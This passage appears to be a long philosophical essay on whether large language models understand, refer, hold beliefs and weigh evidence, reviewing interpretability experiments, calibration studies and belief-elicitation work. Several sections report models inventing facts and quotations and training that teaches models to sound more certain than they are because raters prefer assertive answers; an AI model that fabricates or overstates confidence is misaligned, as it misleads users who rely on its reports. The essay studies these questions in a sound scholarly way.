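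Large language models have far more connections. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, researchers found a pattern of activity that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The pattern therefore affects the model's output, as a concept would.

But Beckmann and Queloz also describe these models as a "motley mix" of good methods, shortcuts and memorised text, all working at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined a rough estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms for the final digits. A correct answer doesn't show which kind of mechanism produced it. On the third account, a model may understand one sum but have only memorised the answer to another.

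In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that internal patterns are too fragile a basis for attributing mental states, and want researchers to start from behaviour. But studying internal patterns and studying behaviour depend on each other more than this suggests. Researchers could call the pattern in Claude a concept of the bridge only because they had seen how changing it affected the model's answers.

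### The dispute since 2023

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cited a survey in which 51% of 480 language-technology researchers agreed, and 49% disagreed, that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that there might be several modes of understanding, each with its own strengths. Models have improved a great deal since then, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as "deeply divided". In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Millière and Buckner attribute this division to a disagreement about the nature of language and cognition, which better models would not settle.

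Some recent sceptics don't rely on the Chinese room. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. They accept that people can still gain knowledge from the outputs. Even if they are right, it would not follow that models grasp nothing, since Nanda's network learned the pattern connecting its answers without meaning anything by them.

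*Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) reports a different objection, which Pinell bases on the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. On this view, understanding requires taking part in shared practices and a tradition of interpretation, which language models do not do. This is persuasive for reading a poem or a legal document, where what counts as a good reading depends partly on such a tradition, but less so for understanding why a bridge stands up.

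Whether understanding is a feeling or an ability affects what we can conclude about what a machine can do. Masley notes that people who say AI can't really think often infer that it will never discover anything new. This doesn't follow if understanding is a feeling, since a machine could make a discovery without having the feeling. If understanding is an ability, a new discovery would be evidence that the machine has it.

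## Can a system trained on text mean anything by its words?

When a person concludes that there is no red marble in the box, her conclusion is about marbles. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. Franz Brentano revived the term from medieval philosophy in 1874 and argued that everything mental has this property and nothing physical does. A person can look for Atlantis, which doesn't exist, but a stone can break only a real window. Beliefs, unlike stones, can also be wrong about things. If a language model's states aren't about anything, they can't be right or wrong, so evidence can't count for or against them as it can with a person's beliefs.

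A map of Paris is about Paris only because people made it and use it as a map. Searle used three examples to distinguish this kind of intentionality, or aboutness, from others, and *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) discusses them. A thirsty person's desire is about drinking whatever anyone else thinks, so it has original, or intrinsic, intentionality. The French sentence for "I am very thirsty" has only derived intentionality, because its meaning comes from the people who speak French. A lawn has neither kind, though we talk as if it did when we call it "thirsty".

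Many sceptics grant that a model's sentences have derived meaning. The philosopher Emma Borg, for example, thinks they are meaningful although the model itself has no original intentionality. Cappelen and Dever doubt that even people have original intentionality, if that means content that comes from nothing outside them. Someone who thinks quarks come in three colours got the word "quark" from other people, and evolution shaped what she can see. But she would still be thinking about quarks if she were the last person alive, while a map that nobody could read would arguably be only ink. So the useful test is whether a model's states would be about anything if nobody interpreted them, regardless of where their content came from.

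### The dictionary and the octopus

Someone who knows no Chinese and looks up a word in a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese will find only more words they don't know. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, thought that learning Chinese as a second language from such a dictionary alone would be difficult, though codebreakers manage something similar by relying on a first language and their knowledge of the world. He thought that learning it this way as a first language would be impossible, and that a machine that has only symbols faces that task. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how such a machine's symbols could be about anything, independently of what they mean to us.

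Harnad proposed tying the basic symbols to the senses. A system would learn which visible features distinguish horses from everything else and attach the word "horse" to whatever has them. It could then learn other words from descriptions, such as "zebra" from "a horse with stripes".

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the problem to language models. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, then cuts the cable and starts answering them itself. It has never seen a coconut and could not pick one out from a pile of objects. Bender and Koller conclude that it has learned the form of the language without the meaning.

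They also expected the octopus to fail when asked something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell the story with an octopus that may never be detected. The sceptic must now say that its messages would mean nothing even if they were always sensible. The messages themselves can't support this claim, so the sceptic needs a theory of what gives words and thoughts their content. Philosophers have several such theories, which have different implications for language models.

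### Names and their histories

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine two sources of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Some ants at a picnic happen to trace it in the sand, and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts it to you. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, whereas the ants have said nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model is more like Luke or the ants.

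Suppose Luke's only substantial belief about Peano comes from a single sentence he read, which is false of Peano but true of Gödel. When Luke says "Peano", he still refers to Peano. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained such cases by the history of the word. Someone gave Peano his name, others picked it up, and a chain of uses leads from Luke back to Peano. Similarly, a person who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to elms when she says "elm", partly because she defers to experts. The octopus's failure to pick out a coconut therefore doesn't show that its word "coconut" refers to nothing.

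The text that a model learns from has the same history. If a model trains on the sentence that Luke read and then repeats it, a chain of uses leads from its word "Peano" to Peano. But the theory also requires the speaker to belong to the community that uses the name. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts Kripke's view that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker he heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen say that an implicit intention like a small child's would be enough, and they leave open whether models can have one.

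Their main claim is that isolation from the world is no obstacle to reference. They imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text and learns to write fluently. Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. But Izzy is human, so readers probably assume he has the intention that is in dispute for models.

On this theory, models meet the requirement about history, but nobody has settled whether they meet the one about intention. Even if they do, this kind of reference tells us little about how a system reasons, since Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing true about him.

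### What an internal state is for

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the states inside a model, as well as its words, can be about anything. They argue that tying words to sensory images, as Harnad proposed, only moves the problem to the images, which must also be about something. Harnad himself said that a stored image of a horse no more means a horse than a picture in a camera does.

They rely instead on theories that philosophers developed for animals. An internal state represents something if it carries information about it, and if evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it carried that information. Hearts are for pumping blood because evolution preserved them for doing so. Similarly, certain neurons in the visual system are for detecting edges, so it is an error when one fires without an edge present. If representation were only correlation, such errors would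 be impossible, because a neuron that sometimes fired without an edge would simply represent something else that its firing correlated with.

Language models plausibly meet the requirement about information. Most people who wrote about coconuts had seen them, so their text carries indirect information about coconuts. Most people also rely on other people's reports when they think about enriched uranium.

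The requirement about selection is harder to meet, because the first phase of training rewards predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to the later phase, in which developers reward helpful and factually accurate answers. Training then preserves internal states that help to produce true answers because those states carry information about the world. How well this argument works depends on what the training rewards. If human raters choose whichever answer looks true to them, training may preserve states that track the raters' opinions. Rewarding only answers that a program can verify avoids this problem, but such programs mostly check mathematics and code, not claims about the physical world.

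Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues found patterns inside it that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed the pattern for a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board. The model had to track the board to predict legal moves, so training selected internal states that tracked it. This is good evidence that text prediction can select for more than word patterns. But ordinary prose doesn't determine the world as completely as a list of Othello moves determines the board, because Othello has strict rules and a game can exist as nothing more than a list of moves.

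The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively minor final stage of training could determine whether a model means anything, when models were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how well a system performs and whether its states mean anything are separate questions. Suppose an untrained network started, by chance, with exactly the weights of a trained one. They accept the strange consequence that it would give the same answers but its states would be about nothing, because no process had selected them.

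*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without this kind of grounding, and the lucky network suggests that one could. Defenders of the theory can reply that content still explains why the trained network succeeds, while the lucky one succeeds by chance. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that a representation's direct connection to the world is what matters here, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

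### A word's place among other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that the octopus story goes wrong earlier, in assuming that reference determines meaning. We understand "justice" although there is no object to point to, and "aphid-sized accordion" although presumably none exists. Even a postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or, among intelligent ants, consist of a scent. Roughly, it is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery, and reference is an optional part of that meaning.

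A model therefore has a concept to the extent that its internal states relate to one another as the corresponding concepts do in people. Colour words provide a test. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only on text, a few colour words and the amounts of red, green and blue light that computers mix to display each one. Pure red, for instance, is 255, 0, 0. GPT-3 then did well at giving the numbers for other colour words, so it had probably learned from text how the colours are related. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, because human concepts produced the text just as gravity produced those movements.

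These relations can't fully determine the meaning of every word. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have made the same inferences with the word "water" while talking about different liquids. "And" is different, because any symbol that combines with "true" and "false" in the right way means "and". So there is a good case that models that reason reliably with "and" and "or" have those concepts, but only a partial case that they have the concept "stamp".

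It is unclear how much of the network of relations must match. A stamp collector and a child connect stamps with different things, but we still say both have the concept of a stamp. We should allow a model's network to differ from a person's as much as the collector's differs from the child's.

### The intentional stance

You can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed your undefended queen, even if you know nothing about its code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance, and held that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs in the only sense in which anything does. In his view, the patterns in the system's behaviour are real, but no further fact inside it could show that a fully successful interpretation is mistaken. Dennett applied this to people too, and denied that their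 intentionality is original in a way that a machine's could not be.

On this view, we have to be able to predict what a model does by treating it as a believer, and with current models we often can. If you mention a nut allergy and ask for a cake recipe, you can predict that the recipe won't include marzipan by assuming that the model knows what marzipan contains and is trying to help. But if you had assumed that GPT-4 was trying to count letters correctly, you would not have predicted that it did so much worse with 29 than with 30. The strategy works better for some tasks than for others, and Dennett would say that no deeper fact determines whether the model is a believer in the cases in between.

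Critics object that this makes content too easy to have, since we can also predict a thermostat by saying it wants the room warmer. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a minimal case of a believer. Someone who thinks a thermostat has no beliefs at all will want a theory of what it lacks.

### Arguing from plain observation

Cappelen and Dever think that all these theories are too uncertain to start from. They start instead from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions such as "What is the capital of France?" They argue that understanding a question requires knowing what its words mean, and that knowing something requires having beliefs. Answering is also an action, which requires intentions, and intentions require goals. From steps like these, they conclude that language models are complete linguistic and cognitive agents, though with minds that may differ from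 ours in many ways.

Cappelen and Dever treat each link as good evidence, not as a definition, so they don't need functionalism. They also think stories like the octopus and the Chinese room do little to weaken their case, just as the mere possibility that Jones is innocent doesn't make us less suspicious when we find him standing over a body with a knife. They treat grounding in the same way. Everyone knows that people can use "Paris" to talk about Paris, although no theory of reference is generally accepted. Cappelen and Dever say we know this about ChatGPT too, so it must meet whatever conditions the correct theory sets.

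Cappelen and Dever defend the starting point by arguing that people are excellent at detecting minds, and that hundreds of millions of users have detected one in current models. But users also credited ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, with understanding. Cappelen and Dever answer that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that a lasting impression may still be wrong, and that better performance could simply strengthen the illusion.

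This reply is stronger when we ask how much the fluent answers are worth as evidence. That depends on the ratio

P(fluent answers | the model means something) / P(fluent answers | it means nothing).

Fluent answers are very strong evidence that a human speaker means something by them, because we know of no other way a person comes to talk sense on every subject. But developers train language models to produce text like ours, so a sceptic expects fluent answers whether or not the models mean anything by them. Similarly, finding Jones with a knife is weak evidence of murder if he is an actor on the set of a murder film. The number of users who think a model means what it says adds little evidence, because they could all be making the same mistake, just as nearly everyone sees the equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal.

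Cappelen and Dever could answer that nobody has shown that a system can talk this well and mean nothing. That is a fair point, since the sceptic has only assumed that a system that means nothing would be likely to talk this well. But to estimate how likely that is, we need some idea of what meaning requires, and therefore the theories that Cappelen and Dever hoped to do without.

### Would a body help?

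Some people think a model can't have a mind like ours because it has no body. The AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated, and that most of our knowledge comes from interacting with the physical world. This is different from claiming that a model's words refer to nothing, since a model could refer to coconuts and still know less about them than a child who has tried to open one.

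Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither senses nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. In an early version of their paper, they imagine a device that records everything people see, hear, feel and do, and a model that learns to predict what comes next in the recordings. This model would connect "coconut" with how coconuts look and taste and how much they weigh. Yet it would have interacted with coconuts no more than a text model has, because it too would have learned from records of other people's experience, though much richer ones.

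Coelho Mollo and Millière's verdicts on real systems depend on how those systems were trained. CLIP, an early model, learned to match pictures with captions. They doubt that its states represent the things in the pictures, because training rewarded only correct matches. This seems too strict, since a state that tracks dogs would help a model match pictures of dogs with captions about dogs, much as tracking the board helped the Othello model predict moves.

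Tools can shorten the chain between a model and the world. A model that consults a weather service receives a reading that depends on today's weather, not on its training text. On the selection theory, whether such readings give the model's states new content depends on whether training rewarded the model for using them well. It is also unclear what would have the content. In a later post on the Brains blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it would be the language model, the whole system of model and tools, or a process that runs through both.

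SayCan, a robot system from 2022, used a language model to break spoken instructions into steps, which a separate controller carried out. The developers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so connecting it to a robot didn't change the functions of its internal states. Newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, learn from images, language, joint positions and movements together. Training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the robot act successfully, for example by lifting a cup. On the selection theory, these are among the best candidates for machine states that are about physical objects.

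The case for embodiment is stronger when it is about how rich a concept is. Piantadosi and Hill expect a machine to come closest to human understanding if it perceives and acts in an environment like ours. That is plausible for "slippery" and "heavy", but it is hard to see what a body would add to a machine's understanding of "if" or "prime number".

### Same content, different process

Two reasoners can share content without sharing a process. Luke and a historian of logic both refer to Peano, though they share almost no beliefs about him. Similarly, the person who draws two rows of marbles and the model that follows one supposition could both represent the absence of a red marble. A model's states could also have content that doesn't match ours. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may track features of the world that help it predict text but don't correspond to any human concept.

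Two systems can also share a process without sharing content, at least on theories that make content depend on history. People on Earth and Twin Earth could reason about their rivers in the same way while thinking about different liquids. The network with the lucky weights performs all the same operations as its trained counterpart, but on the selection theory only the trained network represents anything. A machine could therefore be strongly equivalent to a person and still not share the person's thoughts.

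If meaning depends only on the relations between internal states, or on successful interpretation, the lucky network's words mean whatever its twin's words mean. No experiment on the two networks could settle whether their words mean the same thing, because both would give the same answers, make the same mistakes and pass through the same internal states.

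## Does a language model hold beliefs and weigh evidence?

A doctor who suspects kidney disease will order a test, tell a colleague who asks that the disease is likely, and reconsider when the results arrive. The same belief underlies all three. Experiments may not settle what gives a language model's states their content, but they can show whether any of those states function as a belief does, by guiding actions and reports and changing in response to evidence.

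Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models do not weigh evidence and have no mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs. In their view, a model therefore differs in kind from a person even when its answers are accurate. They support this with a general argument about how models produce text and a list of seven "fault lines" between human and machine judgment.

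### Text as a random walk

Software generates a language model's text one token at a time, drawing each token according to the network's probabilities. Quattrociocchi and colleagues picture the tokens as points joined by weighted lines, and the text as a random walk between them. In this picture, a conclusion is merely where the walk stops. True and false sentences come from the same probabilities, so a falsehood is not a malfunction. A larger model only estimates the probabilities better.

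This describes the output correctly but leaves out where the probabilities come from. In the marble problem, the probability of "pink" after "therefore no" depends on all the premises. A map with fixed weights would need a separate point for every possible text. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts that are 1,000 tokens long. No network could store a table of that size, so it has to compute the probabilities as it goes. One network might do this by working through every way of filling the box, and another by picking up that such puzzles often end in "no", but both would produce a random walk.

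When a person writes an essay, as when a language model generates text, each possible next word has some probability given the words so far, and the finished text is one of many possible texts. We don't conclude from this that the person has no beliefs, because her beliefs are part of what makes some words more probable than others.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They say that a model asked who first walked on the Moon gives the statistically most likely continuation and only appears to reason. That is plausible for a famous fact, but a new logic problem has no familiar continuation to repeat. Floridi and colleagues also point out that whether a process counts as random can depend on how we describe it. If Jones wears a suit on exactly the days when his morning coin toss comes up heads, his clothes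 look random to the neighbours but not to anyone who sees the coin. The software can also be set to pick the most likely token every time, which removes the random draw, and it would be odd if that setting determined whether the model had beliefs.

Floridi and colleagues add that models produce explanations without checking them against reality, unless other systems help them. But a detective who never leaves his study can't check his theories either, and scientists depend on instruments to check theirs.

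A better reason for doubt is that the first phase of training rewards likely text, true or not. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that we can't infer how a system reaches its goal from the goal alone. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people keep track of the truth in many areas because it helped them do that. Keeping track of the truth might also help a network predict text. This reply shows only that a model could have beliefs, so we still need evidence that it does.

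### The seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgment into seven stages and set a stage of machine processing beside each.

| Fault line | What they say about people | What they say about language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social life | Start from text |
| Parsing | Recognise objects, people and intentions | Cut strings into tokens |
| Experience | Use remembered events, intuitive physics and learned concepts | Use statistical associations between words |
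| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason with causal models and imagined alternatives | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Cannot notice it and must always answer |
| Value | Express values and have something at stake | Predict words and have nothing at stake |

Several rows of the table describe people by what they achieve and models by their machinery. The parsing row, for example, compares recognising a situation with cutting up a string. The human counterpart of cutting up a string is light striking the retina, which doesn't recognise objects either. Any recognition in a model would have to happen in later layers. If we described a person only as ions crossing cell membranes, we would find no causal models or goals in her. Bechtel and Mundale's rule that both sides of a comparison need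 the same level of detail applies here too.

Theories of content address the questions about reference in the grounding row. Researchers can test the claims in the rows on causality and metacognition.

### What the news experiment measured

Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw on *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people and models judge news sites. Six models received the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites. NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sources, had classed 1,188 of them as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable. The models returned a verdict on each site and lists of keywords to justify it.

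For three of the models, the ratings matched NewsGuard's on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites. These models did worse on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini rejected 33% of them. All three were much more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned right, and this pattern persisted when models saw only the web address. This is good evidence that the models relied partly on associations with an outlet's name or politics. However, a person who knows a newspaper's reputation can also rate it from its name.

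For the comparison with people, 50 Italian speakers each rated six sites from a set of 31. They chose the five most important of six criteria, looked at each homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. A group of programs built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. The programs agreed with NewsGuard less than the models had on the English sites, but the people's verdicts showed no meaningful agreement with it.

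Both people and programs ranked factual accuracy first. Loru and colleagues suggest that this reflected comprehension and deliberation in the people but only statistical correlations in the programs. The shared first choice can't show this difference, because either process could have produced it. People and programs differed in their other choices, but in ways that fit this explanation poorly. People favoured criteria about manipulative language and professional writing, while the programs gave more weight to whether a site disclosed its owners, as professional fact-checkers do. If relying on surface features such as writing style means that a reasoner isn't really judging, many of the human participants weren't judging either.

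In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, a Scientific American article for general readers, Quattrociocchi reports that people justified their ratings with outside facts and experience, while models referred to patterns in the language. But the prompt for the main task told the models to judge "solely on the contents of the webpage", which discouraged them from mentioning outside facts. The published version of the study is more careful, claiming in its summary only that models "may rely" on word associations (quoted in MindBlog's *The illusion of judgment in LLMs*, 2025).

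### Knowing when to say "I don't know"

Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models "lack metacognition entirely". They argue that an unsure person can withhold judgment, while a model has to produce another token and is only producing likely words when it writes "I'm not sure". But "I don't know" is also made of tokens, so having to produce one doesn't force a model to guess. It is more useful to ask whether a model expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong.

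A reasoner is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. The usual measure, which *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes, sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ_b (*n*_b/*N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where *n*_b is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 50 answers and 60% confident in another 50. If it gets 45 of the first group right and 20 of the second, the error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A low error doesn't prove self-knowledge, because someone who claims 50% confidence in every answer to an evenly balanced true-or-false quiz could score perfectly by flipping a coin.

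In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, meaning that their confidence closely matched how often they were right. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would get a question right. The models did this well, though their confidence was less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

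In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues found part of a mechanism for tracking what a model knows. Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to decline questions about people unless patterns of activity that respond to familiar names switch the refusal off. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a person they had invented, the model said it could not find him. When they artificially activated the patterns for a known answer, it replied that he plays chess. The refusal therefore depended on an internal signal about what the model knew. This is strong evidence against the claim that models have no metacognition at all. The signal is crude, though, because a model can recognise a name, know nothing else about the person, and make something up.

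Models still make things up. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in a book about how AI reshapes reality. Some of this overconfidence comes from training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the model was well calibrated after the first phase of training and less so after the later phase. *The Polite Liar* argues that human raters prefer assertive answers to hedged ones, so models learn to sound certain. A model could then have well-calibrated internal probabilities but still write only confident sentences. That would be a serious fault in how it communicates, but it would not mean that the model has no measure of its own uncertainty.

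People's ability to suspend judgment is also fragile. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions that the AI usually got wrong, such as the colour of a team's uniform in a film. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to the AI's advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Because of how the questions were chosen, the fall in accuracy is not evidence about AI advice in general. But the participants had the metacognition that models supposedly lack, and a fluent answer was enough to stop most of them from using it.

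Some critics of the seven fault lines conclude that human and machine reasoning differ only in calibration. They argue that both people and machines act on uncertain evidence when their confidence passes some threshold and hesitate below it, but that people learn the threshold from the consequences of their actions, while models learn it from patterns in text. This account works well for metacognition but less well for motivation and value, because two equally well-calibrated reasoners could differ in whether they care about being wrong.

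### Four tests for a belief

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models work with regularities in text rather than representations of the world. The network trained on Othello moves is a counterexample, at least for a small world, because its predictions changed to match when researchers altered its internal record of the board. In a similar experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model activated a representation of Texas before answering Austin. When they replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered Sacramento.

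Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies in which models did substantially worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships. Those failures are a reason not to trust a model's causal reasoning in unfamiliar cases. But the model may still represent some causal relationships, just as a student who makes mistakes about unfamiliar machines may still understand how a lever works.

A representation of Texas isn't yet a belief that Dallas is in Texas. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

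- Accuracy: the state should mostly mark true claims as true on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: a model that accepts a claim should reject its negation, and rewording the claim should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the same kind of state should mark truth in the same way across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it decides what to write.

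High accuracy alone does not show that a probe measures a model's beliefs. Researchers had trained probes, small separate programs that read a network's internal vectors, to tell whether a model was processing a true or false sentence. On common facts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, about what guessing would give. The probes had apparently detected some other property that went along with truth in the original sentences. The model may still have beliefs that the probes failed to measure.

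Later work used better tests. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark altered models' internal states so that the models treated simple false statements as true and true ones as false. This is direct evidence that the models use those states. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tests whether a model's answers are coherent by also asking about related facts. For example, if a model answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, we can check whether it also rejects Sydney. A model that has only memorised the first answer may fail this check.

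### One number behind sixteen answers

Economists can find out what a person believes by paying her for good forecasts. Suppose she states a probability *x* and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *x*² if it doesn't. If she really thinks the probability is *p*, she expects to receive

*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²),

which is highest when *x* = *p*, so honesty pays. Herrmann and Levinstein thought this wouldn't work with language models, which can't collect the money and might not care about it. They concluded that researchers should look inside the model instead.

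*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) shows that behaviour can reveal a good deal without any payment. The study used 500 cases from each of three areas. A model had to decide whether to test a patient for kidney disease, read a game of Werewolf and judge whether a certain player was secretly the werewolf, or predict which version of a social science experiment would give the higher average result.

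They asked each model 16 questions about every case. Some asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision and described the same choice in different ways, for example as a bet or as a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. A bet that wins *r* points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't is worth taking when the probability of the event is above 1/(*r* + 1). A model offered two points should therefore make the same decision as one told to act when the probability is above 33%.

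Smolin and Wilder then asked whether one hidden number *z*, the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. For decisions, they assumed that

logit P(act) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*),

where logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The value of *β* says how sharply the decision depends on the belief. If *α* = 0.69 and *β* = 1, the model is as likely as not to act when *z* is 1/3, and it acts 67% of the time when *z* is 1/2. If *α* = 3.47 and *β* = 5, the threshold is still 1/3, but the model acts 97% of the time when *z* is 1/2.

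Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions remained accurate when they fitted the formula to two areas and tested it on the third. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers combined.

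Weaker models were much less consistent, and the wording affected their decisions. For example, they often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the action was a bet. The strongest models showed little of this. Critics who found contradictory answers in older models may therefore have been right about those models.

At least in these tasks, the strongest models' behaviour meets the requirements of coherence and uniformity, though Herrmann and Levinstein wanted an internal state that meets them. A simple kidney-risk formula with a fixed cut-off could also pass the behavioural test within its one subject, and few people would say it believes anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing in a model persists from one answer to the next.

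### Does it weigh evidence?

Beliefs can be coherent and still wrong, so we also need to test whether a system weighs evidence well. We can do this by asking it about events that haven't happened yet, since it can't have memorised the answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments of this kind for both people and AI systems. Professional forecasters led the bots in those tournaments up to spring 2025, but that result is a poor guide to today's models, which are much more capable.

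A system that matched professionals on many different questions would almost certainly have some effective way of combining evidence, but we couldn't infer from its score whether it combined evidence as people do.

Some findings suggest that language models weigh evidence differently from people. *How Humans and LLMs Differ in Processing Uncertainty in Polarized Discourse* reports that people who perceived more uncertainty in a message saw it as less polarised, while language models rated the two qualities independently. The models weren't necessarily wrong, because a hesitant message can still be divisive.

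Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs also depend on the reasoning it happens to write. They had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each case and give five probabilities after each passage. Roughly half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which passage the model had written. The models were therefore responding to their own reasoning, as a person does when thinking something over. But the evidence was the same every time, so these differences came from chance. Two conversations with the same model can thus end in different beliefs, which makes it unclear whose belief we are measuring. Answers from one conversation usually still helped to predict answers in another, though less well than answers from the same conversation did.

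### Reliable judgment and responsibility

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the word "epistemia" for what happens when plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence, so that a user feels she knows something without having judged it. They say it results from how the systems are built, not from a psychological quirk, and that it persists even when the answers are accurate and well calibrated. In Scientific American, however, Quattrociocchi calls it a flaw in how people interpret the models. The second version is easier to support, because Marcoccia and colleagues found this effect in their participants. The effect would be worrying whether or not the AI had beliefs.

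The first version is difficult to test if accurate and calibrated answers can't count against it. Yet Quattrociocchi and colleagues recommend testing whether models withhold judgment when they should and whether their conclusions hold up when familiar correlations break. These tests are sensible, and passing them would be evidence against the view that a model's design rules out judgment.

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) distinguishes between getting information from a reliable source and understanding why it is true. Hila argues that models offer only the first, because they pass on information that people have already justified. That describes a model that repeats a textbook, but a model that makes a good forecast about next month can't be passing on something people had already established. Hila is more convincing in worrying that users who accept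 correct answers without understanding them may become less able to notice wrong ones.

The fault lines of motivation and value matter most for responsibility. A doctor who misses a disease may have to explain herself to the patient, lose her licence or live with the knowledge of what she did. She will probably remember the case when she sees the next patient. A language model has no licence to lose, and its weights normally stay the same after the conversation, so it doesn't learn from the mistake unless its developers train it again or give it a record to consult. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that a model can defend a judgment only by producing more plausible text. This part of the argument is weak, because a doctor also defends her judgment with words. She differs from the model in that other people can hold her to what she says.

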